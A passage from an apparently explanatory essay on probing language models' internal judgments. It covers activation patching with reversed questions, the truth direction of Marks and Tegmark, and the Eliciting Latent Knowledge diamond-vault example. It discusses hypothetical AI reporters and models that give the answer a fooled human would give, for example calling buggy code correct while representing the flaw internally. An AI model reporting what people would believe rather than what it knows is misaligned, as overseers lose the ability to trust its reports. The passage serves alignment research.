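Changing the judgment raises one result and lowers the other, leaving their sum at 3, while changing the preference moves both the same way and leaves their difference at 2. If changing the activations along one direction raised one result and lowered the other for many wordings, that would be strong evidence that a single judgment is behind the answers. If it affected only one question, the model might be working out a separate verdict for each wording.

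Marks and Tegmark made a change of this kind for simple facts. When they moved a model's activations along the truth direction they had found, the model treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Nobody seems to have published the full test for toxicity or jailbreak labels with reversed questions. The test requires access to the network's activations, so outsiders can't run it on the Claude and GPT models in Huang's experiment.

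A null result would be hard to interpret, because the model might store the same information elsewhere. The test also can't show whether the preference is a fixed bias toward the word "yes" or comes from prior odds.

### Reporting what is true or what people would believe

Even if patching finds an internal variable that drives the answers under every wording, that variable might represent what a person would say about the material rather than what the model has worked out. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People see the vault only through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still shows it, and the AI's internal model of the vault might include the theft.

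To find out what the AI's internal state represents, people train a reporter, a system that reads that state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on answers from cases they believe they understand. At least two reporters would fit those answers. One translates what the internal state represents, and the other works out what a person watching the camera would believe. They agree whenever the camera can be trusted, but after the theft the first answers "no" and the second answers "yes".

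The second reporter resembles a model under the typical-answer view, since it gives the answer a person would write. But it would probably pass every test with reversed questions, because a person fooled by the camera consistently says that the diamond is there and denies that it is gone. A probe for that person's belief would also satisfy the loss that Burns and colleagues used.

For many labels, it hardly matters whether a model holds its own judgment or predicts what people would say. Whether a comment is toxic depends largely on how people would judge it, so a model that predicts their judgment well also labels comments well. The difference matters more in code review, when a program has a flaw that most reviewers would miss. A model could represent the flaw internally and still answer "no" to "Is there a bug here?" and "yes" to "Is this code correct?", because a typical reviewer would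 give those answers.
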